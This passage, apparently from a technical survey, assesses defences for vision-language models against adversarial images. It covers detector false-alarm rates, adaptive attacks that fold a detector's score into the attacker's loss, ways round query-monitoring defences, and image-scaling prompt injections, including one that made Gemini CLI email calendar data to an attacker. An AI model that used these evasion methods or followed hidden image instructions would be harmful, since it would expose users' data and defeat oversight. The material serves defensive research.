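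The encoder score does most of the work. On its own it reached 92.19% on meta-instructions with 32 reference images, slightly below VLMGuard, and 94.71% with 64. A defender therefore needs examples of the attack in advance, and the paper doesn't test references from one kind of attack against images from another. This makes the label "training-free" less of an advantage than it sounds. (Zhong and colleagues also mark MirrorCheck as needing training, although Fares and colleagues describe it as a method that needs none.)

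The comparison leaves out CIDER and *VLMShield* (2026), a defence against malicious prompts that appeared two months earlier. It also omits an adaptive attack, even though an attacker with access to the encoder could add DE-FIVE's score to the loss and use PGD to lower that score.

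## False alarms, evasion of detectors and monitoring of repeated queries

The share of flagged images that are malicious depends heavily on how rare attacks are, so an assistant's developer can't work it out from DE-FIVE's AUROC of about 95% on meta-instructions alone.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose an assistant reads one million images, 100 of them malicious, and its detector catches 95% of the malicious images and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The detector raises 95 true alarms and 49,995 false ones, so about one alarm in 527 is true. If 10,000 of the million images were malicious, about one alarm in six would be true.

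This hypothetical detector is better than any in DE-FIVE's comparison. If the scores of harmless and malicious images follow bell curves of equal width, its error rates correspond to an AUROC of 99%. A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, and the table shows the effect under the same assumption.

| False-alarm rate | Malicious images caught, out of 100 | Harmless images flagged |
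|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 49,995 |
| 1% | 83 | 9,999 |
| 0.1% | 58 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 33 | 100 |

At the strictest setting, a quarter of the alarms are true, but the detector misses two thirds of the attacks. Confirming that setting would also take about 30,000 harmless images without a single false alarm, which is what a developer needs to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01%. Fares and colleagues tested MirrorCheck on 1,000 clean images at a time, and DE-FIVE's test on meta-instructions used 25.

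Two detectors with the same AUROC can also differ greatly in usefulness. Suppose detector A scores 90% of malicious images above every harmless image and scores the other 10% the same way as harmless ones. Detector B scores 90% of harmless images below every malicious image and scores the other 10% the same way as malicious ones. Both have an AUROC of 95%, but A can catch 90 of the 100 attacks without any false alarms, while B has to flag about 90,000 harmless images to catch as many.

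A test set with a large share of attacks can make a detector's alarms look much more reliable than they would be where attacks are rare. Zhang and colleagues tested their detector, JailGuard, on two attacks for every three harmless inputs, a ratio they describe as simulating real-world data. On text, JailGuard caught 86.1% of attacks, and 80.6% of its alarms were true. With the same error rates and 100 attacks per million inputs, only 0.06% of its alarms would be true. Many of the false alarms came from open-ended requests, such as one for names for a chat group, because the model answers them differently every time. A user who often makes such requests would repeatedly trigger false alarms.

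### What a product can do with a flag

Blocking the image is the simplest response, but in the example it would reject nearly 50,000 harmless images to stop 95 attacks. That might be acceptable for a service with few users and a lot to lose, but hardly for a general assistant.

Purifying flagged images instead of blocking them inconveniences honest users less, because they still get an answer. It also takes less compute than purifying every image. At DiffCAP's speed of about 1.1 seconds per image, purifying a million images takes about 306 GPU-hours, while purifying only the flagged ones takes about 15. But an image that evades the detector skips the purifier, so an attacker needs to beat only one of the two defenses. Purifying may also protect less well than blocking, as it did with CIDER.

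A flag can also trigger a slower second check. Zhang and colleagues put JailGuard's cost at roughly one cent per prompt at GPT-3.5 prices, so checking a million inputs would cost about $10,000, while checking only the flagged ones would cost about $500. If a second detector had the same 95% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate and made its mistakes independently, about 2,500 false alarms and 90 correct ones would remain. Real detectors probably share some mistakes, since an unusual but harmless image may trigger both.

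A user asked about a flagged image has little basis for deciding whether it is safe, because they can't see the perturbation. Someone who has dismissed many false warnings will probably dismiss a true one as well.

Restricting tools seems the most promising response to a flagged image for assistants that can send email, open links or buy things. The assistant answers the question about the image but takes no such action until the user confirms it. A false alarm then doesn't affect a user who only wanted a description. The restriction would help against an image like the one Bailey and colleagues built to make an assistant email the user's private text to the attacker. It wouldn't help against an image that makes the assistant give a slanted answer about a share price, because that attack doesn't need a tool.

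Zhang and colleagues also suggest saving blocked inputs so developers can study them and retrain the model on them. In the example, 99.8% of the saved images would be harmless, so somebody would have to sort them first.

### Adding the detector to the attacker's loss

So far the detection rate has been a fixed number, but an attacker who knows about the detector can lower it. If the detector gives the image a score $D$ and flags it above a threshold $\tau$, the attacker solves

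$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(p,\,x+\delta),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\max\big(D(x+\delta)-\tau,\;0\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

The first term pulls the model towards the attacker's answer. The second term penalises a detector score above the threshold and is zero for any image that passes. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two. If the detector is random or blocks gradients, the attacker can use EOT and BPDA, just as they can against a purifier. If the two aims conflict, the attack may need more steps or a larger budget. But the detector adds only one constraint, and the attacker can adjust 150,528 values in a 224×224 image.

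Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tried to evade ten detectors from seven papers, all built for image classifiers. They considered three attackers. The weakest knew the classifier but not that a detector existed. The second knew how the developers had trained the detector but had neither its parameters nor the exact training data. The strongest knew both the classifier and the detector's parameters.

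Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors with a stronger attack than the original tests had used. As a result, six did much worse than their developers had believed, even against the weakest attacker. The strongest attacker defeated all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

When the detector was itself a neural network, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier into one larger classifier that had an extra class for "adversarial". If $Z_i(x)$ is the classifier's raw score for class $i$ and $D(x)$ is the detector's raw score, positive for suspicious images, the extra class gets the score

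$$\big(D(x)+1\big)\,\max_i Z_i(x).$$

Suppose the highest ordinary score is 10. If the detector outputs 0.5, the extra class scores 15 and becomes the merged classifier's output, but if the detector outputs −0.3, the extra class scores only 7 and the top ordinary class is the output instead. A successful ordinary attack that targets a chosen wrong label in the merged classifier must make that label score higher than the extra class, so it also evades the detector.

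Metzen and colleagues built a detector that reads the classifier's inner layers, and it caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, with a false-alarm rate of 28%. The merged attack evaded it completely, with perturbations that were 34% larger on average but still invisible. Keeping the detector secret gave little protection. In one test, an attacker who trained a substitute detector on separate data got 84% of images past the real one, and 98% with a somewhat larger perturbation.

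One of the ten detectors looked much stronger at first. It ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged images whose predictions varied, much as JailGuard checks for disagreement between answers. The merged attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to their own loss function. The detector's score came from probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no single weight could balance the attack's two aims. They then switched to a different loss. If they had stopped at the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector was fairly robust.

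Another detector worked on handwritten digits because the border pixels in that collection happened to be almost always black, and the attacks had left faint marks on them. Carlini and Wagner found no such difference on colour photographs. An assistant's detector tuned on photographs could make the opposite mistake and flag clean charts and screenshots, because their sharp lines put energy into high frequencies just as some perturbations do.

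### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a limit on how much easier it can be to detect an attack than to classify the attacked image correctly. The result concerns classifiers that can also reject an image. Such a classifier is robust on a clean image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it accepts $x$ and labels it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

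From any such detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$. Given an attacked image $\hat x$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, the new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that image.

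The search always succeeds, because the clean image $x$ is itself within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other image $x'$ first, but

$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon ,$$

so $x'$ lies within the range where the detector never accepts an image and mislabels it. The label is therefore correct. Error-correcting codes have the same property, since a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

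A detector robust at 8/255 thus gives a classifier robust at 4/255, but nobody could run this classifier. Each of the 150,528 colour values can take 9 values, so the search covers more than $10^{143{,}000}$ images. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ gives an equally impractical detector at $\varepsilon$.

The impractical classifier is still useful for checking claims about detectors. It needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited more by a shortage of data than of computing power. If a detector's claimed performance implies a classifier far better than any known one, either the detector's developers have unknowingly made a breakthrough or their tests were too weak.

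Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. He calculated each one's claimed robust accuracy by subtracting the classifier's ordinary error rate, the false-alarm rate and the rate of missed attacks from 100%. The claims for 12 of the 14 implied a classifier far more robust than the state of the art. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% for perturbations of length 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at half that length. Feature squeezing had a claimed robust accuracy of at least 67% on ImageNet at length 1.0, compared with 54% for a robust classifier at 0.5. One detector for handwritten digits was claimed to withstand perturbations longer than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, which would let an attacker turn one digit into another.

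Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that were not designed to evade them. The results for certified defences, which are mathematically guaranteed, fit the theorem much better. A certified classifier for CIFAR-10 reached 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

The theorem doesn't show that robust detection is impossible, or that any particular claim is false. Detection can still have a real advantage, since doubling the perturbation budget is a large gain. Tramèr thinks an efficient version of the construction is implausible but doesn't rule it out. The proof doesn't cover patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality used above. Results given only as an AUROC can't be checked this way, including the headline figures for DE-FIVE and VLMGuard.

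Tramèr's proof is about classifiers, but it uses labels only to decide whether an output is right. It should therefore extend to a VLM if one can say which answers to a question about the clean image are acceptable. A detector that reliably stopped every slanted answer for perturbations up to 8/255 would then imply that an assistant could answer without the slant for perturbations up to 4/255, though such an assistant would be impractical.

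### Adaptive tests of detectors for VLMs

MirrorCheck, which generates an image from the VLM's caption and compares it with the input image, has the most detailed published test. Fares and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the VLM, the image generators, all ten encoders and the detection procedure. The attacker couldn't predict the detector's random choices, so it averaged over them using expectation over transformation (EOT).

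Gradients can't pass through the caption because it consists of discrete words. Fares and colleagues therefore used the real caption in the forward pass and replaced it with a small network, the adapter, in the backward pass. They trained the adapter on 34,000 pairs to convert the VLM's internal representation of an image into the input that the image generator takes. The attack took 100 steps within a perturbation budget of 8/255.

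MirrorCheck was right 71% of the time with one encoder and the highest noise setting, nearly 95% with three encoders and less noise, and about 99% with ten encoders. Fares and colleagues also report that it withstood a second adaptive attack with a different objective.

This attack was, oddly, easier to detect than an ordinary one, which is one reason to doubt these figures. Tramèr's argument gives another. If clean and attacked images count equally, 98% accuracy means that the false-alarm and miss rates add up to about 4%. If that held for the worst possible attack at 8/255, it would imply that a captioning system could almost always resist attacks at 4/255. The ImageNet classifiers in Tramèr's comparison kept 55% accuracy at 1/255 and 30% at 5/255. The comparison is rough because captioning differs from classification, but the gap is very large.

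A simpler attack might also do better. Because the attacker chooses the false caption, they could have a generator draw it in advance, then push the image's embedding towards the drawing's on all ten encoders, without computing gradients through the generator or the adapter. The 100 steps are also few compared with the 2,000 used for a self-interpreting image.

Zhang and colleagues discuss an attacker who knows how JailGuard selects which parts of a text to alter. JailGuard changes sentences with many frequent words more heavily, so an attacker could manipulate the word counts to steer those changes elsewhere. They argue that JailGuard would then work about as well as if it altered the text at random, and that the attacker can't predict the exact positions. This argument applies to text. For images, the attacker would average the loss over rotations, blurs and reduced colour depth so that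 all eight altered copies produce the attacker's answer. Yang and colleagues already averaged over several such operations for other reasons. An image that still works after all of them would also produce consistent answers, so the attacker may not need a separate loss term to evade the detector.

CIDER, VLMGuard and DE-FIVE appear to have no published tests against adaptive attacks. VLMGuard's final stage is a small classifier that takes the VLM's internal vectors as input, much like the Metzen detector that Carlini and Wagner evaded. An attacker without the classifier's parameters could train a substitute. Attacking CIDER would take more computation because the attacker has to compute gradients through a diffusion denoiser, but attacks on DiffPure already do this.

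Detectors may still be worth having against attackers who don't adapt. Zhong and colleagues describe the attacker for DE-FIVE as unskilled. In their example, a job applicant uses an automatic tool to hide an instruction in the photograph on a résumé, and when a manager asks an assistant for a neutral summary, it replies that the applicant is highly recommended for interview. The applicant probably knows nothing about the detector. The tool's developer might, however, and one update would let every user benefit from that knowledge.

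### Watching for repeated queries

Attackers who can't compute gradients leave different evidence because, as Jain and colleagues explain, they have to rely on either queries or transfer. Of the 65 works their survey tabulates, 36 assume an attacker without access to the model's internals, and 16 assume full access.

A query attack estimates the gradient by trial and error. The attacker submits an image $x$ and $k$ copies, each changed slightly in a random direction $u_j$, and computes

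$$\hat g=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\mathcal{L}(x+\sigma u_j)-\mathcal{L}(x)}{\sigma}\,u_j .$$

The attacker uses the directions that lower the loss to decide how to change the image. With 50 directions per step and 200 steps, the attack sends more than 10,000 nearly identical images. Each one may look harmless alone, but a company that keeps a record of the images it receives can notice the series. This method is called stateful detection.

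Blacklight, which Huiying Li and colleagues presented in 2022, efficiently detects attacks that send many similar images to an image classifier. It rounds the pixel values so that tiny changes mostly disappear, computes hashes of many overlapping stretches of pixels, and stores a small selection of them as the image's fingerprint. If a new image shares enough hashes with an earlier one, Blacklight treats both as part of an attack and rejects the query. It compares images across accounts, so an attacker can't evade it by opening a new account. In its developers' tests, it identified all eight query attacks, often after a handful of queries.

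Ryan Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that attackers can adapt to defences that reject similar queries, because they can learn from each rejection that two images were too similar. Their attack first sends test queries to find how different two images have to be to pass. It then spaces its later queries at least that far apart and draws a new one whenever the defence rejects one. The larger spacing makes each gradient estimate cruder, but success rates against recent stateful defences still rose from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets, within reasonable numbers of queries.

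Monitoring for repeated queries would also cause many false alarms on an assistant that it might not cause on a classifier service. A user may ask five questions about the same chart, and an assistant that operates a computer may take a screenshot every few seconds while little on the screen changes. Blocking near-duplicate images would interrupt both uses. A company could look only for long series of slightly changed images, but an attacker could then make more queries before the first rejection.

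Stateful detection has no series of attack queries to examine when the attacker computes the perturbation offline, on their own GPU with a public model, and relies on transfer. The company's assistant receives only the finished image, when a user asks about the page that contains it. If the page is popular, many assistants will fetch the same file, but this doesn't distinguish it from a popular harmless image. Once someone has recognised the image as malicious, the company can use its record of queries to block further copies and find the users who have already received an answer based on it.

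## Instructions that appear only after an image is resized

In an image-scaling attack, the attacker prepares a large image that turns into a different picture when software shrinks it. The user sees the original, while the model receives the shrunken version. If that version contains a written instruction, the result is an indirect prompt injection. The attacks described so far make a model misread its input, but this one works when the model reads its input correctly. It also depends on resizing, which often weakens gradient-based perturbations.

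### One pixel in sixteen

When an assistant shrinks an 896×896 image to 224×224 with nearest-neighbour scaling, the simplest method, the software copies one pixel from each 4×4 block and ignores the other 15. An attacker can therefore determine the entire small image by setting only 50,176 of the 802,816 original pixels.

An attacker might want black letters to appear in a light grey area where every pixel has the value 200. The attacker sets the one sampled pixel to 0 in each block that belongs to a letter. This lowers the block's average from 200 to 187.5, so a person viewing the full-size image sees a slight darkening at most, but the letters are solid black in the small image.

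The sampled pixel changed by 200 levels, whereas the usual budget of 8/255 would let the attacker change each pixel of the small image by only 8 levels. A scaling attack therefore makes large changes to a few pixels instead of small changes to nearly all of them.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, explain which scaling methods are vulnerable. Let $\beta$ be the factor by which the image shrinks in each direction, and $\sigma$ the width in source pixels of the window from which the software computes one output pixel. For a square image, the share of source pixels that matter is at most

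$$r\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}.$$

Nearest-neighbour scaling has a width of $\sigma=1$. Bilinear and bicubic scaling, which take weighted averages, have widths of 2 and 4 in the versions of OpenCV and TensorFlow that Quiring and colleagues inspected. The table gives the resulting limits.

| Reduction in each direction | Nearest-neighbour | Bilinear, fixed window | Bicubic, fixed window |
|---|---|---|---|
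| 4 | 6% | 25% | 100% |
| 8 | 2% | 6% | 25% |
| 16 | 0.4% | 2% | 6% |

An attacker can move down the table by supplying a larger image. Even where the software reads every pixel, it may give some pixels much more weight than others, which leaves the attacker a limited opportunity to hide instructions.

### From classifiers to assistants

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, introduced the attack against image classifiers. They looked for the smallest change $\Delta$ to a source image $S$ that makes its shrunken version match a target picture $T$:

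$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|\Delta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\mathrm{scale}(S+\Delta)-T\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

The classifier doesn't appear in this formula, so the attacker needs to know only the scaling method and the output size. The same image works on any model that uses the same scaler.

In their standard example, people see a sheep but the classifier receives a wolf. They also attacked cloud services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, whose preprocessing was secret. They needed about 150 test images to search the likely combinations of scaling method and size. They then hid a sheep in 935 pictures of other things. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent classified every picture as a sheep or goat, and Azure tagged more than 60% of them "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. After the researchers reported the problem, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed it and were working on a fix,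 while Microsoft acknowledged it and was discussing solutions. A year later, Konrad Rieck, one of Quiring's co-authors, said in a TU Braunschweig press release (2020) that nobody had yet reported a real attack.

Because a VLM can read, the hidden picture can also be a sentence telling it what to do. The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this in August 2025, in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*. Its researchers succeeded against these products:

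- Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant
- Vertex AI Studio with a Gemini model
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface, reached through a separate command-line tool
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

The most serious result was on Gemini CLI. A user uploaded an image that looked harmless, but shrinking it revealed text. The text made the assistant use Zapier, a service that connects applications, to email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker.

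The calendar theft depended on several conditions. The researchers had installed the Zapier connection with its default configuration, which approved every tool call without asking the user. Gemini CLI showed no preview of the shrunken image. The researchers also had to identify each product's scaling method, which they did by submitting test patterns such as checkerboards and slanted edges. Without automatic approval, the hidden text could still have changed an answer, but Gemini CLI could not have sent the data unnoticed.

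Trail of Bits reports no vendor replies or fixes in its account, so the demonstration doesn't establish which of these products are still vulnerable.

A later attack, *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025), repeatedly adjusts an image based on the target model's replies. The paper tested 20 images on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and reports success rates of 87% and 91% for its two search methods, although its abstract gives 84.5%. The success rate is identical to the rate at which the model gave any unintended answer, so it is unclear how often the model followed a hidden instruction. The average distances reported correspond to a typical change of 18 to 22 grey levels per colour value, which people could often see, although Zeeshan and Satti call the changes imperceptible.

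### Reading every pixel

The most direct defence is to make the scaler use every source pixel. Area scaling does this by setting each output pixel to the average of its block. In the example above, the output would be 187.5 instead of 0. To get a black output pixel, the attacker would have to blacken all 16 source pixels, which would make the letters visible at full size too.

Quiring and colleagues tested two attacks designed for area scaling. Both produced the intended small image every time, but they largely overwrote the original picture. The typical error per colour value was roughly 95 levels for one attack and 118 for the other. When the attacker could choose the source image that best suited each target, the better attack's error fell to about 40 levels, just within the limit the researchers had set for a possibly successful attack. On inspection, however, the target picture was still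 visible in the altered image.

Other antialiased methods also widen the window as the image shrinks, but they weight the pixels unequally. Pillow, a widely used image library, does this for bilinear and bicubic scaling. In a study with 36 participants, people always noticed the hidden picture in images made for these two methods, but they missed it in most images made for OpenCV and TensorFlow when the image was shrunk by a factor of more than 5. An attack adapted to Pillow reached its target class in none of 120 cases with bilinear scaling and in one with bicubic, and that image showed obvious traces. According to *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020), antialiasing reduces performance by only a couple of percent and eliminates the threat in the form studied there.

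The hidden images in these tests were photographs of objects, and text may be harder to suppress. After area scaling, the letters in the example still have a value of 187.5 against a background of 200. Such a faint trace didn't fool a classifier, but a VLM that is good at reading low-contrast text might still read it.

A second defence from Quiring and colleagues removes the trace. The defender knows which pixels the scaler will sample, so a filter can replace each one with the median of its unsampled neighbours. For a fourfold reduction, the filter's window is about 8×8 pixels. In the example, nearly all the neighbours have the value 200, so the black pixel returns to 200 before the image shrinks. A faster version copies a random neighbour instead.

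No ordinary scaling attack reached its target class through either filter. The median filter recovered the classifier's original prediction for at least 99.6% of attacked images, and the random filter for 88% to 98%. An attacker who knows about the median filter has to change about half of the pixels in a window to control its median. In the tests, the filter blocked these attacks until the attacker could change 40% of each window, and changing 20% already left clearly visible marks on the image.

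### Text that survives averaging

Trail of Bits advises against relying on a less vulnerable resizing algorithm, and a newer attack that works differently from the earlier ones supports this advice. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to build letters out of the broad light and dark areas of a textured scene, such as foliage or woven fabric. The fine texture distracts from the letters at full size and disappears when the image shrinks. Averaging can't remove the letters because they are part of the picture at a coarse scale.

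The researchers generated 300 images of 512×512 pixels. They counted an image as a success if a VLM's description of it contained the hidden text when the image was shrunk but not when it was full size. They didn't test whether people could see the text. The table gives the average success rate on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash.

| Width after shrinking | Average success rate |
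|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 pixels | 17.68% |
| 224 pixels | 6.85% |
| 336 pixels | 5.60% |

The effect is strong only when the image shrinks to a small thumbnail. Gemma 3 and the original Qwen-VL take larger images than any in the table, so this attack would matter mainly where another part of the system makes thumbnails first.

Reading the text also rarely led to action. In a test with web-browsing agents, Gemini 3 Flash noticed a hidden instruction in 68% of cases, compared with 37% for the baseline. It took a relevant harmful action in 4.0% of cases, compared with 2.3% for the baseline. For GPT-4o, the action rates were 3.7% and 1.7%. If each rate covers the 300 benchmark cases, the differences in action rates amount to five cases for Gemini 3 Flash and six for GPT-4o, which could be due to chance.

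In a separate test on 100 images, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence. It succeeded 67% to 69% of the time with area scaling, a median filter, blurring, random masking, or JPEG compression followed by area scaling. The median filter in this test used 3×3 neighbourhoods and was not the selective filter described above, but the selective filter would probably fail too, because the neighbouring pixels belong to the same coarse letters.

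### Comparing the large and small images

A detector can look for the change that scaling causes. The simplest version shrinks the image, enlarges the result to the original size and compares it with the original. A harmless picture comes back slightly blurred, but a picture of a sheep that was altered to become a wolf when shrunk comes back as the wolf.

In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) set each detector's threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1%. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, this comparison was right 98.5% of the time when the attack replaced the whole picture. When the attack changed only a small area, accuracy fell to 49.7%, no better than guessing, because most of the image still matched. This is a serious weakness in defending against prompt injection, since a short instruction needs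 only a small strip of the image.

Frequency analysis was better at detecting attacks on small areas. The scaler samples pixels at regular intervals, so the attacker's changes also repeat regularly and produce peaks at predictable places in the image's frequency spectrum. Looking for these peaks gave up to 100% accuracy on whole-picture attacks and 89.8% on small areas. But the frequency methods failed against attackers who knew about the detector, while pixel comparisons still worked, so the researchers recommend using both.

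For text, Zhao and colleagues propose ScaleGuard, which compares what a model reads at different image sizes, not the pixels. It examines the image at 512 pixels and in nine smaller versions, covering three sizes and three scaling methods. ScaleGuard rejects the image if text that is absent at 512 pixels appears consistently in the smaller versions. It lowered the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% on 70 images. After the attacker retrained the generator on images that evaded the detector, ScaleGuard lowered the rate from 42.5% to 15.0% on 40 other images.

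The retraining used only eight evading images and one round, so a more persistent attacker might do better. ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 clean images in the first test, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%. It also examines ten views of every image. The success rates depend heavily on the scoring. Under a stricter judge, the first pair of figures was 15.7% and 5.7%.

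### Size limits and previews

If a service accepts only images that already fit the model, it doesn't need to shrink them, so the attack can't work on the service's side. Trail of Bits recommends limiting upload dimensions for this reason. The drawback is that users have to resize large photographs and screenshots themselves. If an app resizes the images without showing users the result, the attack can work there instead. A looser limit still helps, because shrinking an image less leaves fewer ignored pixels to exploit.

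If a system must shrink images, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user exactly what the model receives, including in command-line tools. A preview helps against this attack because the hidden instruction is readable text. It would not help against a gradient-based perturbation, which looks harmless in the preview too. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size original instead, which made the deception more convincing. The preview has to show the output of the last resizing step without resizing it again. Someone also has to look at it, so a preview can't protect an agent that fetches images from web pages on its own.

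Purification works poorly after the image has been resized, because the instruction then consists of ordinary letters. In the grey example, they differ from their background by 200 levels, far more than the noise that DiffPure typically adds. Small print might blur, but large letters would probably survive. Before resizing, the payload is a grid of isolated odd pixels, which a purifier might well smooth away, though it would have to process a much larger image. Detectors that look for unstable answers have a similar problem, because the model reads the text the same way after a slight blur or rotation.

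A filter that searches images for written instructions also has to read the resized version, since the full-size one may contain no legible text. But Trail of Bits considers the strongest defence to be requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive tool call. This would have interrupted the calendar theft whichever scaling method Gemini CLI used.

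## The cost to ordinary image understanding, from photographs to screenshots

Transformations and purifiers alter every image they receive, including the harmless ones that make up most of what an assistant reads. This hardly affects captions. LLaVA scored about as well on clean photographs with the DiffCAP purifier as without it. But a caption needs only the main objects in a picture, and people also ask assistants about road signs, receipts and web pages, which can require finer detail.

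### Questions about objects and questions about words

Fu and colleagues tested their defences on 500 images from each of two sets of questions about photographs. VQAv2 asks general questions about the scene, while TextVQA asks questions that require reading words in it. The table gives the percentage of questions that LLaVA-1.5 answered correctly. The attacker did not know about the transformation or purifier.

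| Defence | TextVQA: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | VQAv2: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (retrained encoder) | 20.7 | 12.6 | 9.3 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE (retrained encoder) | 27.6 | 15.8 | 10.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |
| JPEG-DL | 34.6 | 27.2 | 21.1 | 68.8 | 60.8 | 45.8 |
| DiffPure | 20.9 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 67.3 | 65.8 | 66.0 |
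| DiffCAP | 28.3 | 29.0 | 28.9 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 68.5 |

On clean images from TextVQA, which tests reading, LLaVA lost 44% of its correct answers with DiffPure, 24% with DiffCAP and 7% with JPEG-DL. On VQAv2, which asks general questions, it lost 10%, 6% and 8%, so JPEG-DL did the least harm to reading but no less than DiffCAP to general question answering. The three methods ranked the same way for OpenFlamingo on clean TextVQA images, where it scored 23.8% with no defence, 23.4% with JPEG-DL, 18.6% with DiffCAP and 13.6% with DiffPure.

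DiffPure did about as well on attacked TextVQA images as on clean ones, but only because it made much of the text unreadable in both. Against perturbations of size 4/255, it performed the same as JPEG-DL, which damaged clean images far less.

If a defence loses $c$ points on clean images and gains $g$ points on attacked ones, it increases the total number of correct answers only when the share of attacked images exceeds $c/(c+g)$. With these figures, that threshold for TextVQA at 4/255 is 11% for JPEG-DL, 23% for DiffCAP and 42% for DiffPure. For VQAv2 it is 11%, 6% and 10%.

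An ordinary assistant presumably receives far fewer attacks than that. Purifying every image is therefore justified only if an answer chosen by an attacker does much more harm than an ordinary misreading. If it did a thousand times as much harm, DiffCAP would be worthwhile on TextVQA once about 3 images in 10,000 were attacked.

Preparing for stronger attacks lowers accuracy on clean images more. DiffCAP reduced LLaVA's clean TextVQA accuracy from 36.9% to 25.1% on a sample of 100 images when it used the minimum amount of noise that Fu and colleagues set for perturbation budgets above 4/255.

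Questions about whether an object is in the picture at all are at the other extreme. On a benchmark of these yes-or-no questions, DiffCAP raised the score of a larger LLaVA model by 0.5 to 1.3 points, a small gain with no sign of harm.

### Why letters are easily lost

Suppose that a printed 3 and a printed 8 differ in only six colour values, by 60 grey levels each. At time 0.075, DiffPure adds noise with a standard deviation of 32 levels. Someone who knew exactly what both digits looked like would still misread the noisy image about 1% of the time. At time 0.15, Nie and colleagues' setting for ImageNet, the error rate would be about 13%. If the print is faint and the digits differ by only 20 levels, the error rate is 23% even at time 0.075.

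The denoiser can't recover what the noise has destroyed, so it has to guess. A guess about a dog's fur doesn't change the answer, because the dog covers thousands of pixels in the photograph, but a guess about six pixel values in a price does. The diffusion model has learned mainly what photographs of objects look like, which helps it very little in choosing between two equally plausible digits. The wrong digit may also come out perfectly sharp, with nothing to show the VLM or the user that it is wrong.

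Fu and colleagues' other tests suggest that the size of the details in an image matters more than an unfamiliar style. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which one digit fills the picture, CLIP correctly classified 75.2% of clean images, and 79.6% of attacked images with DiffCAP. For both black-and-white sketches and photographs, CLIP's accuracy on attacked images with DiffCAP was about 10% below its clean level.

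None of these tests used documents, charts or medical scans, though Fu and colleagues suggest recalibrating DiffCAP's threshold for medical or satellite images. Wang and colleagues, who developed DiffPure-VLM, provide somewhat closer evidence using MM-Vet, a benchmark that includes reading text and solving mathematical problems. Adding Gaussian noise of about 26 grey levels, without purification, lowered InternVL2's score from 59.9 to 54.4, MiniGPT-4's from 26.7 to 24.0 and LLaVA's from 33.0 to 31.3.

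Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the three models to tolerate noise. This made them less likely to give toxic replies, but only MiniGPT-4, whose score rose to 27.3, got better at answering questions about noisy images. InternVL2's score on those images fell from 54.4 to 52.5, and LLaVA's fell from 31.3 to 29.8.

I expect purifiers to affect small, faint features on a medical scan much as they affect faint print. A purifier could erase a small lesion or add a plausible one, and caption scores on holiday photographs don't measure how often that would happen.

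### Seconds and memory

Fu and colleagues timed the defences on attacked COCO photographs. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, DiffCAP took about 1.1 seconds per image and used at most 2.5 GB of GPU memory, while DiffPure took 2.3 seconds and used 2.7 GB. JPEG-DL took 0.01 seconds on an ordinary processor. A retrained encoder adds no time once training is finished.

The memory needed is small compared with what the VLM uses, since its 7 billion parameters alone take up 14 GB at two bytes each. DiffCAP spends nearly all its time denoising. Each round of adding noise and checking the embedding takes only about 10 milliseconds.

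A second's delay is tolerable for a photograph that a user uploads once. An agent that operates a browser may read a new screenshot at every step, so a 30-step task would take 33 seconds longer with DiffCAP and 69 seconds longer with DiffPure. This assumes that a screenshot takes no longer to purify than a photograph, which is optimistic.

### Perturbed pictures on web pages

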